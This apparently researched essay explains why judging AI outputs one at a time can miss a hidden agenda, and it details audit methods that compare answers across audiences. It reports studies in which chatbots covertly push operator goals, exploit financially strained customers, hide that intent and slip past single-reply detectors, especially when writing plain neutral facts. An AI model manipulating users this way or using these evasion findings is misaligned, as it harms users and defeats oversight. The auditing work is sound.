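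On the other hand, an agency that wanted only division should have been willing to set enthusiastic pro-Clinton accounts against its pro-Trump ones, and it rarely did. Its right-wing pages backed Trump consistently from July 2015, while its accounts for all three audiences attacked Clinton. It posted some pro-Clinton tweets, but on Facebook and Instagram DiResta and colleagues found only one favourable item, an event that invited Muslims to march in her support. They think the agency expected the march to create tension and hurt her. That may be right, but counting even a pro-Clinton item as anti-Clinton makes the theory hard to refute.

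The share of posts about the election is also a poor guide to the agency's priorities. Most posts on a typical page only expressed pride in the group, and a page that has won its readers' trust with a thousand such posts may need only a few about voting. Both aims seem to have been real, and one post could often serve both. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers and government investigators generally accept both aims, so the dispute is mainly about their relative weight.

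Eady and colleagues examined whether the Russian messages worked. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, and matched their answers to the posts in their timelines. Only 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent saw about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

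The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarization, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. But the study is observational and covers only Twitter. It provides little evidence about Black users of Facebook and Instagram, who were the agency's main targets on those platforms.

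### Similar operations with a language model

OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (June 2025) describes an operation of Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of divisive American issues, for platforms such as X and Bluesky. Its operators no longer had to write each side's posts themselves. OpenAI says it banned the accounts after a lead from Meta.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group, which invented personas of people living in the United States and of Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the country. The group asked ChatGPT for code to automate its logins and manage its interactions across several platforms. It also had ChatGPT polish its internal work reports, which showed OpenAI methods that readers of the posts could not have seen.

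In both cases the goal belonged to people who used ChatGPT as a writing tool, and their audiences read the results elsewhere, so neither case shows an assistant steering its own users. Both show, however, that a provider may hold far better evidence than the messages themselves. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese operation had posted the same images as accounts in another, but judged that this overlap did not conclusively establish a connection between the two.

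## Why judging one output at a time can miss an agenda

Arif and colleagues had analysed a whole Twitter conversation without noticing that Russian staff were writing on both sides of it. Many checks on AI systems use even less information. In *per-output evaluation*, a person or another language model decides whether each output is false, biased or manipulative without seeing the outputs that other users received.

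The argument that this can miss a common agenda has three premises:

1. Each message that serves the agenda can be true and acceptable by itself.
2. The agenda lies in what the system selects, and how often, across many messages.
3. Someone who judges one message sees neither the selection nor the frequency.

If all of this holds, a system with a hidden agenda can pass every check of its individual answers, and checking each answer more carefully will not reveal the agenda.

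The claim about what a judge sees needs some qualification from the start. Anyone who reads the retiree's answer about the stadium can see that it leaves out the cost. What they can't see is whether the assistant makes a habit of it. Suppose an even-handed assistant mentions the cost in 70% of its answers and a steered one mentions it in 60%. An answer without the cost is then only a third more likely to come from the steered assistant (40% against 30%). A judge who thought at first that there was a 10% chance of steering should now think there is a 13% chance. Even if the steered assistant never mentioned the cost, one such answer would raise the figure only to 27%. (These numbers are invented.)

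### Ordinary answers already persuade

An auditor who finds persuasion in a single answer learns almost nothing about whether there is an agenda behind it, because ordinary answers routinely contain persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five chatbots for everyday information or advice, and used a language model to label the persuasive techniques in the replies. The model found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common were appeals to logic, in 69% of replies, and framing, in 34%. An appeal to logic may be nothing more than a reason, so the result is a little less alarming than it sounds.

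*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that acceptable answers can lean the same way. The researchers first made six models pick a side on each of 220 contested questions, on subjects from student debt to wedding etiquette. Then, in fresh conversations, they posed as a user who wanted help thinking the question through and who leaned towards one side in half of the conversations and the other side in the rest. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that the reply favoured the side its model had picked.

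For each pair of scores, they calculated what amounts to a shared tilt towards the model's own side (the average) and an accommodation to the user (half the difference), with zero as the baseline. Suppose one user's reply scores +3 and the other's scores −1. The average is +1, a tilt towards the model's own side, even though the second reply leans slightly against that side. Someone who read only the second reply would have no reason to suspect the model of pushing its own view.

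Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to argue for a given side, which resembles the usual industry test for one-sidedness. All six argued either case at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had picked. When the user wanted help thinking instead, the models favored the side they had picked. They criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if they had picked the opposite side, but in only 16% if they had picked the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own.

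The pull was more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas as on public policy, where two of the models usually declined to reach a verdict. The researchers also used only one English wording for each kind of request, so it is unclear how much the numbers would change with different wording. And such a tilt need not serve any goal. Still, it is normal for an adviser to criticize a user's position, and only comparing the paired replies showed that the models did so selectively.

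### How little one answer reveals about a small tilt

Suppose an auditor can score slant without error. Answers to the same question still vary, because models generate text partly at random and users phrase it differently. Say an unsteered assistant's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1, and an agenda shifts the whole curve towards the bond by 0.03, a tenth of a standard deviation.

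The auditor now receives one steered answer and one unsteered answer and has to say which is which. The best strategy is to choose the answer that favours the bond more. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result which says that no test can beat the ratio of the two probabilities. For two bell curves of equal width, that ratio always rises with the score.) Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the two scores is 0.1 on average and varies with a standard deviation of √2. The chance of choosing correctly is therefore

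Φ(0.1 / √2) = Φ(0.071) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The best possible test of a single answer is right about 53% of the time, and tossing a coin is right 50% of the time.

This quantity is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

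A shift this small can still matter. If an unsteered assistant's answers favour the bond half the time, the steered assistant's answers favour it 54% of the time, which comes to 40,000 extra favourable answers in every million. An auditor with many answers can find it, too, because random variation shrinks in an average. With 100 answers from each assistant, the chance of picking the steered one rises to 76%, and with 1,000 answers it rises to 99%. (How many answers a real comparison needs is a question for the next section.)

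The calculation assumes that the agenda affects only slant. A steered answer might also carry traces in its wording that have no obvious connection with the goal. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports such traces. Amram told one copy of a model that it loved owls and another that it loved trains, and asked both to continue lists of numbers. A base model, which is a language model that has not yet been trained to be an assistant, then calculated each list's probability after a description of an owl-loving assistant and after a description of a train-loving one. The list's score was the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities.

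One list gave an AUROC of 62%. When Amram added up the scores of thirty lists, the AUROC rose to 96%. The bell-curve formula predicts 95%, so the evidence seems to have accumulated much as it would in the stadium example.

In a test closer to a real audit, Amram instructed a model to secretly want to harm the user but act helpful and honest, then removed every answer that revealed any sign of this. Using thirty of the remaining answers, the base model distinguished this model from one with no such instruction with an AUROC of 94%. When Amram showed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, both instructions and asked which had produced each answer, it scored only 48%. The model that had written the answers scored 36%. Amram also added up these judges' scores over thirty answers, so more data doesn't help a judge that uses the wrong features. However, Amram tried the base-model method only on small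 models that got their secret from an instruction, not from training, and the auditor must already have a specific agenda in mind to write the description.

### False alarms when steering is rare

A system could also pursue an agenda in only a few of its answers and behave normally in the rest. Each steered answer may then be fairly easy to recognize, but a judge who reads every answer will also flag many normal ones.

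Srivastav and colleagues tested this for their ten kinds of hidden intention. They set up two small models to show each kind on one topic and to answer normally otherwise. For example, one setup always promoted Mercedes when someone asked about cars, another was evasive about artificial intelligence, and another refused harmless questions about pizza. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 4,000 prompts, about half of which triggered the behaviour, and asked other language models to judge the answers one at a time. They gave the judges either a description of the exact kind of manipulation to look for or only a general request to find manipulation.

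| Judge | Knew what to look for: missed | Knew what to look for: false alarms | Did not know: missed | Did not know: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |

Without a description, Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the innocent answers and OpenAI's o3 missed half of the manipulative ones. Both models are from 2025, and stronger judges may do better. But the newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 (10% compared with 19%) and missed more of the manipulative answers (27% compared with 20%). Some of the false alarms may have been fair, since a judge could have spotted a different kind of manipulation from the one the researchers planted.

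The averages hide a large difference between kinds of setup. When the setup promoted extremist views on immigration or equality, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the cases with or without a description. When the setup was deliberately vague, it caught 77% with a description and only 4% without one. This fits the argument, because a vague answer is usually acceptable by itself, and a judge has no reason to object unless told that vagueness is the problem.

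Srivastav and colleagues then asked what the judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, would be if steering were rarer than in their test. Precision depends on the recall *r* (the share of steered answers that the judge catches), the false-positive rate *f* (the share of innocent answers that it flags), and the prevalence *p* (the share of all answers that the system steers).

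precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Take GPT-4.1's results on needless refusals, with a description of what to look for. Its recall was 99% and its precision was 82%, which sounds excellent. If half of the answers were steered, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%. Now suppose the judge reads 10,000 answers, of which 500 are steered. It catches 495 of them, but it also flags 22% of the 9,500 innocent answers, which is 2,090. Only 495 of its 2,585 flags are correct, so its precision is 19%. If 100 of the 10,000 answers are steered, it catches 99 and raises 2,178 false alarms, and its precision is 4%. (The false-positive rate that the researchers actually measured was 24%, because slightly more than half of the test answers were steered. That lowers the 19% to 18% and leaves the 4% unchanged.)

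The false-positive rate lowers precision the most here. GPT-4.1's rate for the extremist answers was only 1%, so its precision would be 83% if the system steered 5% of its answers and 49% if it steered 1%. An auditor could work with that precision, but extremist propaganda is very different from a message that is acceptable by itself.

Even the poor judge of refusals would be of some use to an auditor who counted its flags instead of relying on each one. It would flag about 2,200 of 10,000 innocent answers, and about 2,585 if 5% of the answers were steered. An auditor who knew the normal rate could tell that something was wrong with the system, but not which answers were steered. This method compares the whole collection of answers with a baseline, however, and Srivastav and colleagues leave audits across many interactions to future work.

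### Tracing a push to the operator

Detecting a manipulative answer and identifying whose goal it serves are separate problems. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies both in customer-service chatbots. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight can take either a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no goal from the operator, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the operator instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

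The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions like this one, each with two options, in fields such as health, housing and travel. They asked each of 15 models for its choice on each decision 20 times, with no operator goal, and kept the decisions on which the model was consistent. They then made the operator's goal the option the model had not preferred, so that any push towards the goal went against the model's usual advice.

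Each customer message mentioned one personal circumstance and was paired with a message that said the opposite but was otherwise identical. For example, "Money is extremely tight for me right now" became "Money is not an issue for me right now". The other three circumstances were anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to. The operator's instructions came in five versions. One contained no goal, one stated the goal plainly, one stated it and told the model to hide it and write like a neutral adviser, one presented it as approved company policy, and one offered points for success. Four circumstances, two opposite messages for each, five versions of the instructions and two replies per case make 80 replies for each combination of model and decision. With 7,745 usable combinations, the total is 619,600 replies.

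Two language models labelled whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited the customer's circumstance, meaning that it used the circumstance as a reason or as pressure to accept. Two people also labelled 300 of the replies. Where the two people agreed, the models' joint label matched theirs 96% of the time.

A goal may make a chatbot pushier with everybody, and a chatbot may exploit people's circumstances without any goal. To separate out the extra exploitation of vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues used a *difference-in-differences*:

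targeting = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*V* is the share of replies to vulnerable customers that are exploitative, and *C* is the same share for their twins. The label 1 means the AI has a goal, and 0 means it does not. In an invented example, a goal raises exploitation from 2% to 20% among customers who are short of money and from 1% to 9% among those who are not. The increases are 18 and 8 percentage points, so targeting, the difference between them, is 10 points.

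Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 of them exploited distress or financial strain to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever pushed a goal. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 14% to 54% when it was plainly stated. Targeting was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 points for distress, each with a margin of error of about two points. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than their twins, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Telling the models to hide the goal cut the share of replies that pushed it to 26%, but targeting of financial strain was still 10.2 points.

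This measure cannot be calculated from a single reply because it requires four sets of replies. An auditor who sees one conversation with a customer has at most one reply from one of those sets.

Jiang and colleagues then tested how much an auditor could still learn from one conversation. They trained small language models as detectors on replies that open-source models had written with a plainly stated goal, then tested them on different decisions, models and instructions. One detector classified whether a push exploited the customer's circumstance. Another classified whether the push came from an operator's goal, since models sometimes push an option without one. The table gives the AUROC for each detector.

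| Replies tested | Does the push exploit the customer? | Did an operator's goal cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goal, open-source models | 89% | 95% |
| Plain goal, closed-source models | 92% | 94% |
| Hidden goal, open-source models | 89% | 61% |
| Hidden goal, closed-source models | 90% | 53% |

When the operator hid the goal, the detectors still recognized exploitation but could barely trace it to the operator. The two human annotators also had trouble, correctly identifying the source of 56% and 66% of the hidden-goal pushes they judged.

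The style of concealment strongly affected how well the goal could be traced. When the operator told the model to hide the goal by writing like a caring friend, the AUROC for tracing it was 88%. When the operator told it to give only plain facts in a neutral tone, the AUROC was 48%, no better than guessing. The second result is the most relevant to the stadium case, where the assistant's answers were also plain facts.

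The experiment probably makes attribution easier than it would be in practice, because every goal opposed what the model would have said by itself. An operator whose goal matched the model's own preference would leave a smaller trace, or none. Even detecting exploitation is less precise when exploitation is rare. When Jiang and colleagues tested their screening detectors on replies with either no goal or a plain one, 9% of the replies were exploitative pushes, and the best detector caught 67% of them with a precision of 65%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. If only 1% of replies were exploitative, the same detector's precision would be about 16%.

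### What shoppers noticed

Most people who read a chatbot's answer don't audit it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

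Only 22.3% of the people in that second group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. In another group, the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent. Fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed any bias. Those who did were mostly right about which books the chatbot had favoured, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all. Shoppers have little reason to be suspicious when choosing a cheap novel, and might be more careful when choosing a mortgage.

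The chatbots' methods support the premise that an agenda can lie in selection. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but a shopper's choice was best predicted by how they treated the other books, which they gave caveats or short, flat descriptions. The researchers did not vary these techniques separately, so this is a correlation. The chatbots rarely made things up. A reader would object to a short, flat description of a novel only on learning that such descriptions went mainly to unsponsored books. Salvi and colleagues could see this pattern because they had the list of sponsored books, which the shoppers did not.

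### What single-output checks can do

Per-output evaluation works well when a message contains something that breaks a rule. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert advertisements into the answers of AI search engines, then trained detectors to find them. Some advertisements praised a product openly, while others mentioned it in passing as one sensible option. The best detector found about 99% of the advertisements, even when they were covert and written by a model not represented in its training data. It flagged only about 0.2% of the clean answers, so if 1% of answers contained an advertisement, around 80% of the answers it flagged would contain one. The choice of detector matters a great deal, however, because on the hardest covert advertisements one of the weaker language-model detectors found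 59% and a simple word-based one found 43%.

This result limits the argument's scope. Some agendas need a message that is unacceptable by itself, such as an undisclosed advertisement, and checking answers one at a time is a good way to catch those. But an advertiser can also use messages that are each acceptable. If a chatbot merely stopped mentioning a rival's product, Heineking and colleagues' detectors would have no product name to find.

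Jiang and colleagues pose a more serious challenge to the premise that someone who judges one message sees neither the selection nor the frequency. When they trained the attribution detector on a mixture of instructions, including hidden goals, its AUROC on hidden-goal replies from closed-source models rose from 53% to 84%, even though it still read one reply at a time. The detector has no access to selection or frequency either, but an instruction to steer can affect a reply's wording, and a detector can learn to recognize that effect. A single output can therefore carry evidence of a hidden goal, as Amram's lists of numbers also suggest.

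How well single-output checks work depends on whether the auditor has the right examples. When Jiang and colleagues left hidden goals out of the mixture, the AUROC on the open-source models was 59.5%, slightly worse than with no mixture at all. Examples of other styles of concealment helped much more. A detector trained on the plain, caring-friend and plain-facts styles reached 82% on the unseen neutral-adviser style. An auditor can produce such examples cheaply with open-source models, so this is a realistic way to improve single-output checks, at least against kinds of concealment that somebody has thought of.

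But the detector handles only replies that push one of two options clearly enough for both labelling models to agree. In the bell-curve calculation, an AUROC of 84% corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, fourteen times the shift in the stadium example. Even a correct detection shows only that an operator wanted one customer to take a voucher. The auditor has to read the other customers' replies to find out whether the same goal lies behind them.

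## How to compare outputs across audiences

To find a goal behind many answers, an auditor has to know why the answers differ. This is hard to tell from real conversations, because retirees and shop owners ask about different things, and the answers they get may differ because of the questions rather than who asked. It is better for the auditor to ask the same questions each time and change only the audience.

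### Asking and scoring

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, propose rules for audits of this kind. Every version of a request should match word for word, apart from the signal about the user. One version might be "I'm retired. What should I know about the stadium bond?" and another "I run a shop. What should I know about the stadium bond?" If the signal is a dialect or a writing style, the wording has to change, and the auditor can only make sure that both versions ask for the same thing. (The signal can also sit in an account's history, and the section on simulated users covers how to build one.)

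The list of questions needs to be balanced too. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found 36 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning statements among the 62 in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire researchers often give to chatbots. A respondent who tends to agree with everything therefore scores as right-leaning. A list that mostly asks what residents would gain from a stadium is unbalanced in the same way.

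Next, the auditor asks every question more than once, because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users shortly before the 2026 midterm elections and sent each question through each user's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two answers with the same setting can differ only by chance. To measure the effect of memory, the researchers therefore subtracted the average gap between answers with the same setting from the average gap between answers with different settings.

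Finally, somebody scores the answers without knowing who received them. In the Princeton audit, two AI judges scored each of the four answers from −3 to +3, with all four presented together in random order. For the bond, −3 can mean wholly against and +3 wholly in favour. Before scoring, the auditor should remove phrases that reveal the segment, such as "now that you're retired", if that is possible without changing the slant.

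### Splitting the slant

The auditor now averages the scores within each segment and splits each average into three parts:

*s*ᵢ = *b* + *T* + *a*ᵢ

The average score of the answers to segment *i* is *s*ᵢ, the average of all the segments' scores is *m*, and the baseline is *b*. The shared tilt is *T* = *m* − *b*, and segment *i*'s accommodation is *a*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − *m*.

Suppose two assistants, A and B, answer questions about the bond, and the baseline is +0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

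| | Retirees | Parents | Shop owners | Average | Shared tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in system A | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Scores in system B | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Accommodation in both | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0 | |

Both systems adapt to their readers by the same amounts, but B also shifts every audience's answers 0.7 points towards the bond. An answer that scores +0.2 could come from either system, since parents typically get that score from A and retirees typically get it from B.

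Comparing segments with each other doesn't reveal a common agenda either. Shop owners' answers score 1.1 points higher than retirees' in both systems, so an audit that looks only for unequal treatment would give A and B the same result. Most audits of how chatbots treat different users, including the one by Abeliuk and colleagues, look for unequal treatment. They are well suited to finding discrimination, but any push that reaches everyone equally cancels out, as it also does in Jiang and colleagues' difference-in-differences.

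The term *a*ᵢ measures a segment's deviation from the average, and it counts as accommodation only if the deviation is towards what the segment already thinks. If a poll found that retirees love the stadium, their −0.6 would need another explanation. An average can also suggest that a tilt is shared when it is not. Scores of +0.1, +0.1 and +2.2 give the same shared tilt of +0.7, although two of the three segments scored exactly at the baseline. The auditor should therefore also report each segment's difference from the baseline, which in system B is +0.1, +0.8 and +1.2.

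### The baseline problem

Changing the baseline changes the shared tilt but not the accommodation. If the baseline had been +0.8, system B would have looked unbiased and system A would have looked biased against the bond.

The most convenient baseline is the same assistant with personalization switched off. Because the model, the date and the operator's instructions stay the same, it is ideal for measuring what personalization adds, which was the Princeton researchers' aim. It can be useless for finding an agenda, because an instruction to promote the stadium also shapes the answers to strangers, so its effect cancels out in the comparison, as noted earlier.

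A user who gives no personal details may still not be anonymous to the model. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that models often have access to a user's full name, rough location and usage data even when memory is off. Even without any information about the user, a model may make assumptions. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models to describe the likely author of an unsigned survey question, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test on strongly partisan questions, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer as the one this person wanted to hear in 75% of cases, and the answer Republicans prefer in 11%. These responses may not reflect how the models actually produce their answers, but they support Törnberg and Schimmel's view that no prompt is neutral, because any wording suggests something about who is asking.

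An auditor can use other baselines, and the choice changes the result. The table applies four of them to system B, again with invented scores.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Shared tilt of B | What the subtraction hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same assistant, personalization off | +0.8 | 0 | Slant that everyone receives |
| Same assistant, a year earlier | +0.6 | +0.2 | Slant that was already there |
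| Other companies' assistants | +0.4 | +0.4 | Slant common to the industry |
| Summary of the expert evidence | +0.1 | +0.7 | Mistakes that the experts share with B |

Comparing a chatbot's outputs with those of an earlier version is a good way to detect a change. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a chatbot the same questions at two dates, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how similar the averages for the two dates are. They then repeatedly shuffle the answers to each question between the dates to see how often chance alone makes the averages that dissimilar. In their experiments, which simulated the later date by changing the model's instructions, the test was right in 95% to 100% of cases. It worked even when the new instructions told the model to let a conspiracy theory guide its answers without mentioning it. The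 test doesn't show the direction of a change, and it can't detect a tilt that was present from the start.

*New York Times* reporters recreated older versions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, by giving the model xAI's past standing instructions, then compared the answers to 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The answers that moved right were mostly about government and the economy, and those that moved left were mostly about social issues. An overall average would have hidden much of that. This method detects only changes in the instructions, so an auditor needs access to the old model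 to find changes from retraining.

Comparing an assistant with those of other companies can reveal what is peculiar to it. For example, a city's instruction to its own assistant to promote the stadium would not affect the others. But assistants from different companies may share a slant. All six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study leaned left on three different questionnaires. If the auditor suspects the operator and not the provider, the provider's model without the operator's instructions is a closer comparison. It is still imperfect, because finished products often have tools and settings that the model alone lacks.

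Of the four, only expert evidence can show what a fair answer would contain, but experts make mistakes and leave things out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was about 11 per note in the first collection and 7 in the second. Over half of all discrepancies in the first collection, including trivial ones, were missing facts, some of which a concise note may be right to leave out. Fox and colleagues therefore built their standard from the transcripts. For the bond, that would mean working from the loan terms and the city's accounts instead of an economist's summary of them.

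*Mirrored questions* need no outside authority, because the auditor asks the system about two matching subjects and uses each answer as the baseline for the other. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, made the same request about each, and had an AI judge compare both answers for unequal treatment, such as caveats that appear on only one side. Phan and colleagues point out that each caveat may be defensible by itself. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies a related method from Anthropic to requests for and against the same position. A judge scores how much each answer hedges or refuses, and the difference shows which side meets more resistance.

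Asking the stadium assistant to argue for and against the bond would probably reveal little, because the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested passed that kind of test and still favoured one side when giving advice. Swapping the project may reveal more, for example by asking about a library bond of the same size. If the assistant usually mentions the library's cost unprompted but hardly ever mentions the stadium's, it is treating the two differently.

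Fairly matched prompts are hard to find, and some differences between the answers are reasonable. For example, an answer about a library has no reason to mention match tickets, because libraries don't sell them. A system can also pass the comparison by being equally evasive about everything, so Phan and colleagues measure helpfulness separately.

Every baseline has some of these problems, so the auditor should use several that would hide different things. A tilt that appears in comparisons with rival assistants, the loan documents and the library bond is much harder to explain away than one that appears in only one of those comparisons.

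### People and AI judges

People are the natural judges of slant, but they disagree. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used a task in which nine people judged whether 50 chatbot answers about state institutions favoured one country over another. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately, but the average of all nine was fairly reliable. For the bond, the raters should include both supporters and opponents, since each group may overlook slant in its own favour.

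AI judges cost less than human judges, but their judgments vary more than their scores suggest. Messing tried three models on the same task with different prompts and settings. Individual set-ups matched the human majority between 66% and 84% of the time, with an average of 76%. Averaging over judges and settings raised this to 80%. The usual error bars don't account for the choice of judge, and collecting more answers doesn't fix that. In Messing's test on ideology scores, 95% intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time.

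A judge with a constant error does less harm. If it scores every text 0.3 points too high, including the baseline, the error disappears when the auditor subtracts the baseline's score from the answers' scores. The error remains if the auditor assumes that the baseline, such as a voter guide, scores 0 instead of having the judge score it. The auditor should therefore mix the baseline texts with the answers in random order and have the same judges score them all. This won't remove errors that depend on style, because a voter guide is written quite differently from a chatbot's answers.

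### What no segment hears

A score for slant may not detect a missing fact. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) uses "omissive bias" to mean leaving out a perspective where it would be relevant, and points out that a scoring scheme must be able to detect such omissions.

AI judges are bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues removed a fact from some medical notes and added or altered one in others, then checked whether AI judges scored each flawed note below the intact version. Across eight designs, the judges did so 79% to 94% of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions hardly helped. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped more, but the better of two methods still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged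 6% of the intact ones.

An auditor of the stadium assistant can write the list by hand, before reading any answers. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) offers a starting point with eight types of omission in news, including missing consequences, comparisons, responsibilities and affected groups. The list should contain facts that favour the bond as well as facts that count against it, or the audit will find omissions in only one direction. For each segment, the auditor then counts how many answers mention each fact. An invented result might look like this:

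| Fact | Retirees | Parents | Shop owners | Other assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on house prices | 92% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| New youth pitches | 8% | 95% | 12% | 45% |
| Match-day trade | 15% | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| Cost, including interest | 4% | 5% | 3% | 85% |
| Name of the architect | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |

The first three rows show ordinary tailoring. The assistant doesn't tell any audience about the architect, but neither do other assistants, and the name hardly matters to a voter. The cost is different because it matters to everyone and other assistants usually mention it, but this one almost never does.

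### Conflicting stances and unequal segments

The formula also works for messages that take opposite sides if the auditor scores their likely consequences. In the earlier turnout example, the campaign's two messages cancelled out on stance, but each improved the bond's lead by 50 votes per 1,000 readers. Both messages therefore score +50 on consequences, so the shared tilt is +50 and the accommodation is zero.

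Real consequences are much harder to score than invented ones. The auditor can ask raters who don't know the suspected goal whether a message would make a typical member of the segment more or less likely to vote. Their guesses may well exaggerate the effect, since Eady and colleagues found little effect from the Russian tweets. A randomized experiment with real readers would be better evidence, but it costs more and may be too small to detect a modest effect.

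So far, every segment has counted equally. Suppose retirees make up 50% of the audience, parents 30% and shop owners 20%. Weighting by size changes system A's average from +0.1 to −0.07, so its shared tilt becomes −0.17. Now suppose only undecided voters matter, and 4% of retirees, 20% of parents and 50% of shop owners are undecided. Weighting by the number of undecided voters in each segment gives an average of +0.34 and a shared tilt of +0.24.

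System A therefore leans against the bond, towards it or neither way, depending on the weights. Size is the better choice for describing what the public read, and persuadability for estimating the effect on the vote. But estimates of persuadability are uncertain, and an auditor who chooses them after seeing the scores can choose the verdict. (System B leans towards the bond under all three weightings, by 0.7, 0.53 and 0.94.)

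### How many answers an audit needs

System B's tilt is large. For a tilt of only a tenth of a standard deviation, the auditor needs far more answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for planning such comparisons. For two independent groups of equal size and spread, it reduces to

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *n* is the number of answers in each group and *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With *d* = 0.1, the auditor needs about 1,570 independent answers in each group.

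This is more than one might expect from the previous section's calculation, because there the auditor already knew that one of the two assistants was steered. Without that knowledge, and with false alarms limited to 5%, an auditor with 1,000 answers per group has only a 61% chance of detecting the steering.

Measuring the shared tilt takes fewer answers per segment than measuring accommodation. If all segments have the same spread and weight, the 1,570 tailored answers can be split across the three, with about 523 from each. Finding an equally small difference between retirees and parents takes 1,570 answers from each group. Large tilts need far fewer. If the standard deviation is 0.9 points, the formula gives only 26 answers per group for system B's tilt of 0.7. That is too optimistic, because the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, according to *Don't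 Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

An auditor who asks 20 questions 80 times each gets 1,600 answers, but those answers are not independent. Some questions draw more favourable answers than others, and repeating them doesn't change which questions are on the list. If half of the variation in scores comes from the questions, the 1,600 answers are equivalent to only about 40 independent ones. On one reading comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the size of one that treated every answer as independent.

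The remedy is to treat all answers to one question as a single cluster. The software in *evalci* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), even corrected error estimates tend to be too small when there are few questions. Twenty questions are therefore a weak basis for general claims.

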